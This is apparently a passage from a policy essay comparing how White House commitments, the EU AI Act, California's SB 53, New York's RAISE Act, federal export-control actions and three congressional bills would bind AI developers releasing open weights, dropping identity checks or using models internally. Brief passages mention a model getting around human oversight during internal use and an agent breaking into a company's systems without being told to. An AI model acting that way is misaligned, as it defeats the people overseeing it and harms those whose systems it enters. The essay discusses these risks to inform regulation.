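All 16 companies described what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Only five published safety evaluations. Companies were most open about what helps sell a model, as one would expect if profit mattered more to them than the promise.

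The promises would do very little in any of the three situations. The security promise covers only "proprietary and unreleased" weights, so it stops applying when the company publishes them. The red-teaming promise would still apply before a major public release, but it doesn't mention models that the company uses only in-house. None of the 30 questions is about customers' identities. A company that broke every promise would face no penalty. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups made the same complaint about newer transparency commitments, which they said "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to."

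### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their developers a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, but not the duties for general-purpose models.

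Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers to document a model for regulators and for businesses that build on it, to have a copyright policy, and to publish a summary of the training data. A developer that publishes its model under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to provide the documentation, unless the model has "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can also designate a model because of its abilities. Under Article 55, developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, whether or not they publish the weights.

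The exemption is therefore a much smaller loophole for frontier models than it first appears, as Constantin pointed out in September. Meta probably couldn't use it for Muse Spark Open anyway, because the Commission's guidelines rule out licences that require separate commercial terms for particular uses, and Meta requires large hosts to agree to such terms.

In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice, which describes one way to comply with these duties. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta is still bound by the Act and has to show in some other way that it complies.

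The code also has a weakness, because a company that signed it doesn't have to protect a model from theft if it is less capable than one that anyone can download. This exemption is mostly sensible, since a thief would gain little, but a model that is weaker overall may still be better at one dangerous task. Each new open release also reduces the number of models that companies must protect.

The EU AI Act requires a company to test a model with systemic risk and reduce the risks before publishing its weights, and to report serious incidents afterwards. The European Commission can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but that wouldn't retrieve copies of the weights that people had already downloaded. A developer might try to avoid the Act by excluding Europe from its licence, as Meta did for some Llama models, but the files could still reach Europe.

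The Act doesn't require identity checks, but a company that dropped them would have to keep the risk down by other means. Regulators would then at least have a reason to ask what had replaced them.

A company may not escape the Act by keeping a model in-house either, as Andrš (2026) explains in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*. The Act's preamble excludes models used purely for internal processes, but only if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. If a company used an unreleased model to write most of the code for its chatbot, a regulator could argue that the model was essential to a product. That argument would be harder to make about a model that only ran experiments.

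### California and New York

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A safety framework is a document in which a company explains how it will manage severe risks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that companies should publish and follow one.

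California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and puts most of its duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must publish and follow a framework, and release a report on each new frontier model by the day they make it available. The law has no exemption for open-weight models.

California's thresholds could still exclude some important open models. By a common rule of thumb, the number of calculations in training is six times the number of parameters used per token, multiplied by the number of training tokens. Muse Spark Open uses about 41 billion parameters per token, so it would cross the EU's threshold after roughly 41 trillion training tokens, but California's only after about 410 trillion. Developers of open models have typically reported using tens of trillions. This estimate leaves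 out later training, which counts under the law and can be substantial, so Muse Spark Open may be covered after all. Moonshot's revenue was far below $500 million early in 2026. If it is still below that amount, Moonshot doesn't have to have a framework, regardless of how dangerous Kimi K3 is.

SB 53 mostly holds a company to standards it wrote itself. If its framework requires customers to prove their identity before using a dangerous model, the company breaks the law by quietly dropping the checks. But it can rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of the change. Outsiders may therefore learn of a reversal after it has happened, whereas the notice recommended earlier would give them 60 days' warning.

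California's penalties are also too small to deter a company that cares only about money. The maximum is $1 million per violation, so the company that saves $20 million a year by switching off its monitoring, with a one-in-five chance of getting caught, would face an expected fine of at most $200,000 for a single violation. The European fine would deter such a company, because the EU can fine a developer 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue. For a company earning $68 billion a year, Anthropic's rate in the third quarter of 2026, that is about $2 billion, so the expected fine could reach $400 million.

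SB 53 is stronger on internal use. A large developer's framework must cover the risks of using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also send the state summaries of its assessments of these risks, normally every three months. California can't order the developer to stop using a model, but officials would at least know that someone had considered the danger. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks, and they may be the only people who can tell the state that a summary is misleading.

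Under the incident rules, developers normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a company's weights, the company might have nothing to report under that rule until someone got hurt. The rule does little to reduce the secrecy that weakens companies' incentive to pay for security.

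The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that dropped this prohibition and brought the law close to California's. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and fines will rise to $3 million for repeated violations.

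The abandoned prohibition would have been the most useful part of the law if a company wanted to publish a dangerous model's weights. The amended law requires the company to describe how it manages the risk, but lets it decide how much risk is acceptable.

### Federal action in 2026

In early June 2026, President Trump signed an order creating a framework for the government to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Participation was voluntary, and officials began to intervene before they had finished designing the framework (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

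On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic took them offline for everyone, presumably because it couldn't tell which customers were foreign. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, the version with safeguards against hacking, stayed offline until 1 July.

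Also on 26 June, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 customers approved by the administration. OpenAI said this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default" and that it expected a wider release within weeks.

Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, from October, notes that the June order disclaims any licensing requirement. But a company that waits for officials to approve first its model and then its customers is in much the same position as one that needs a licence. OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company without the government's approval.

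A voluntary request can work like an order, but only while companies take the threat behind it seriously. Suppose a company would earn $20 million a day from a new model, and officials ask it to limit the release for 14 days. Agreeing would cost $280 million. If the company refuses, it expects a 30% chance of a 60-day ban, which would cost $1.2 billion. Refusing would therefore cost $360 million on average, so the company agrees. If it thought the chance was only 20%, refusing would cost $240 million on average, and it would release the model.

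Officials could use export controls to delay the publication of dangerous weights, but the controls may not be reliable. American export rules generally don't cover technology that anyone is free to download, so the government would have to act before publication. A ban on foreign users also wouldn't stop American employees from using a model inside the company.

The prospect of an order like the one Anthropic received may give a company a new financial reason to keep identity checks, even though its own market would encourage it to drop them. A company that knows its customers' nationalities might be able to keep serving Americans under such an order. If 80% of its customers are American and a shutdown costs $20 million a day, good records would save it up to $16 million a day. This incentive lasts only as long as the company expects such orders.

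### Is government discretion steadier than profit?

Officials can protect people whom a company has no financial reason to protect, and they can act within days. Speed matters most when a company is about to publish a dangerous model's weights, because a law passed a year later would come too late.

But officials' motives change too. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) says that the administration spent months dismissing concerns about national security risks from AI, and mainly engaged with the issue by trying to override state laws. The administration became more cautious after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, but nothing in the June order would prevent a shift back. Trump himself had rescinded the Biden administration's order on AI.

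It is also hard to tell whether officials are using their discretion well. Alex Stamos, who had called Project Glasswing necessary, said that almost nobody in cybersecurity saw a factual basis for the action against Anthropic. He had reviewed an analysis of research on Fable 5 and found no risks beyond those of other public models. The government may have had secret evidence, but The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Courts can't easily check either, because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual lawsuits against federal agencies.

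Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that officials were choosing who got access with "No law. No process. No oversight." Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration over military uses of its models. That dispute may not have influenced the June action, and OpenAI, which had better relations with officials, also had to limit a release. But officials who can stop a dangerous model at their own discretion can also punish a company for refusing to weaken a safeguard.

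O'Brien also reports that Trump had floated the idea of the government owning part of the leading AI companies. If it did, officials who restricted a model would reduce the value of the government's own shares. The public might then depend on two profit motives, the companies' and the government's, that would turn against safety at the same time.

How much discretion helps depends largely on whether that happens. In the earlier example, a company had a 27% chance of dropping a safeguard within three years. Suppose officials would step in if it did, but there is a 20% chance each year that they lose interest for good, or 49% over three years. If the two events are independent, the chance that both have happened by the end is 13%, so the officials cut the risk by about half. But if fear of losing to China made officials lose interest whenever it made the company drop the safeguard, the risk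 would still be 27%.

Government discretion is therefore not inherently steadier than profit. It is useful as a backup to the extent that it depends on different things than profit does.

### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones, but none is law.

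The FRONTIER Act began as a draft called the Great American AI Act, which Trahan and the California Republican Jay Obernolte published in June. The draft, as described in *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Trahan's office, required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to follow a published framework covering the security of model weights and decisions about both internal and external use. For three years, it would also have blocked state laws on the development of AI models. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the block could have included the laws of all three states.

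Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. If Congress had replaced the state laws and a later administration had neglected the federal one, neither would have constrained companies. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act leaves stronger state laws in place, but it lost some support, since Obernolte isn't formally a sponsor.

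The revised bill relies on independent organisations to check companies, and sets no binding federal safety standards. A company that wanted to publish dangerous weights would face an outside check and a possible government block, but no fixed limit on the risk.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would formalise what the administration already does. The Act would be a strong barrier to publishing dangerous weights, but a company could avoid needing approval by keeping its best model in-house.

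The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican, deals with internal use most directly. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The models would have to meet government standards. CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of AI research. This would matter a great deal if, as in the earlier example, a company found that it earned more by using its chips for research than by serving customers with them.

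The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. This rule fits an agent that breaks into a company's systems without anyone telling it to. It fits less well when a criminal downloads the weights and uses them for an attack, because the model then does what its user intended.

The table shows what a company would still have to do in each of the three situations.

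| Instrument | It publishes a dangerous model's weights | It drops identity checks | It keeps its best model in-house |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House promises | Test first, but with no penalty for failing to | Nothing | Nothing |
| EU AI Act | Test, reduce the risks and report incidents | Control the risks in other ways | Perhaps the same duties, depending on how it uses the model |
| SB 53 | Publish a report and follow its own framework | Follow its framework or publish a new one | Assess the risks and send the state summaries |
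| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California |
| Federal discretion | Whatever officials demand in time | Whatever officials demand | Probably very little |
| FRONTIER Act | Undergo outside checks and obey any order to stop | Probably follow its own framework | Probably cover the risks in its framework |
| MONITOR Act | Get approval first | Keep them only if the approval requires it | Probably very little before a release |
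| SAFE AI Act | Pass government tests and meet standards | Keep them only if the standards require it | Pass government tests and obey any limits on research |

Identity checks have the weakest protection. This weak protection may be right, since a fixed rule requiring passports would burden honest customers and could become obsolete. But a company that drops the checks should have to show that it can still catch people who return under new names. Regulators could include this requirement in the standards under the SAFE AI Act or make it a condition of approval under the MONITOR Act.

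The proposals also differ in what happens if officials do nothing. The MONITOR Act keeps a model off the market until it is approved, while the FRONTIER Act lets it go on sale unless someone blocks it. The SAFE AI Act has binding standards, but it allows rather than requires CAISI to limit the pace of research, so a future administration that disliked the limits could decline to set any. Representative Sara Jacobs, one of the bill's sponsors, is quoted in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) as wanting a law under which safety "never depends on a company's promise". Under this bill, safety would still depend partly on officials' willingness to use their powers.

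Requiring approval would delay harmless models too if the regulator had too few staff. The June draft behind the FRONTIER Act authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, plus fees from the industry. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter averaged about $185 million a day. A regulator with so much less money than the companies it supervises might approve models too slowly, or approve them without looking closely.

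The SAFE AI Act's other serious weakness is delay. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. If Congress passed it in February 2027, they would start in August 2028. Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2 in less than eight months. Congress could make pre-publication tests for dangerous weights mandatory as soon as the law passed, because publishing them is the one decision that no later rule can undo.
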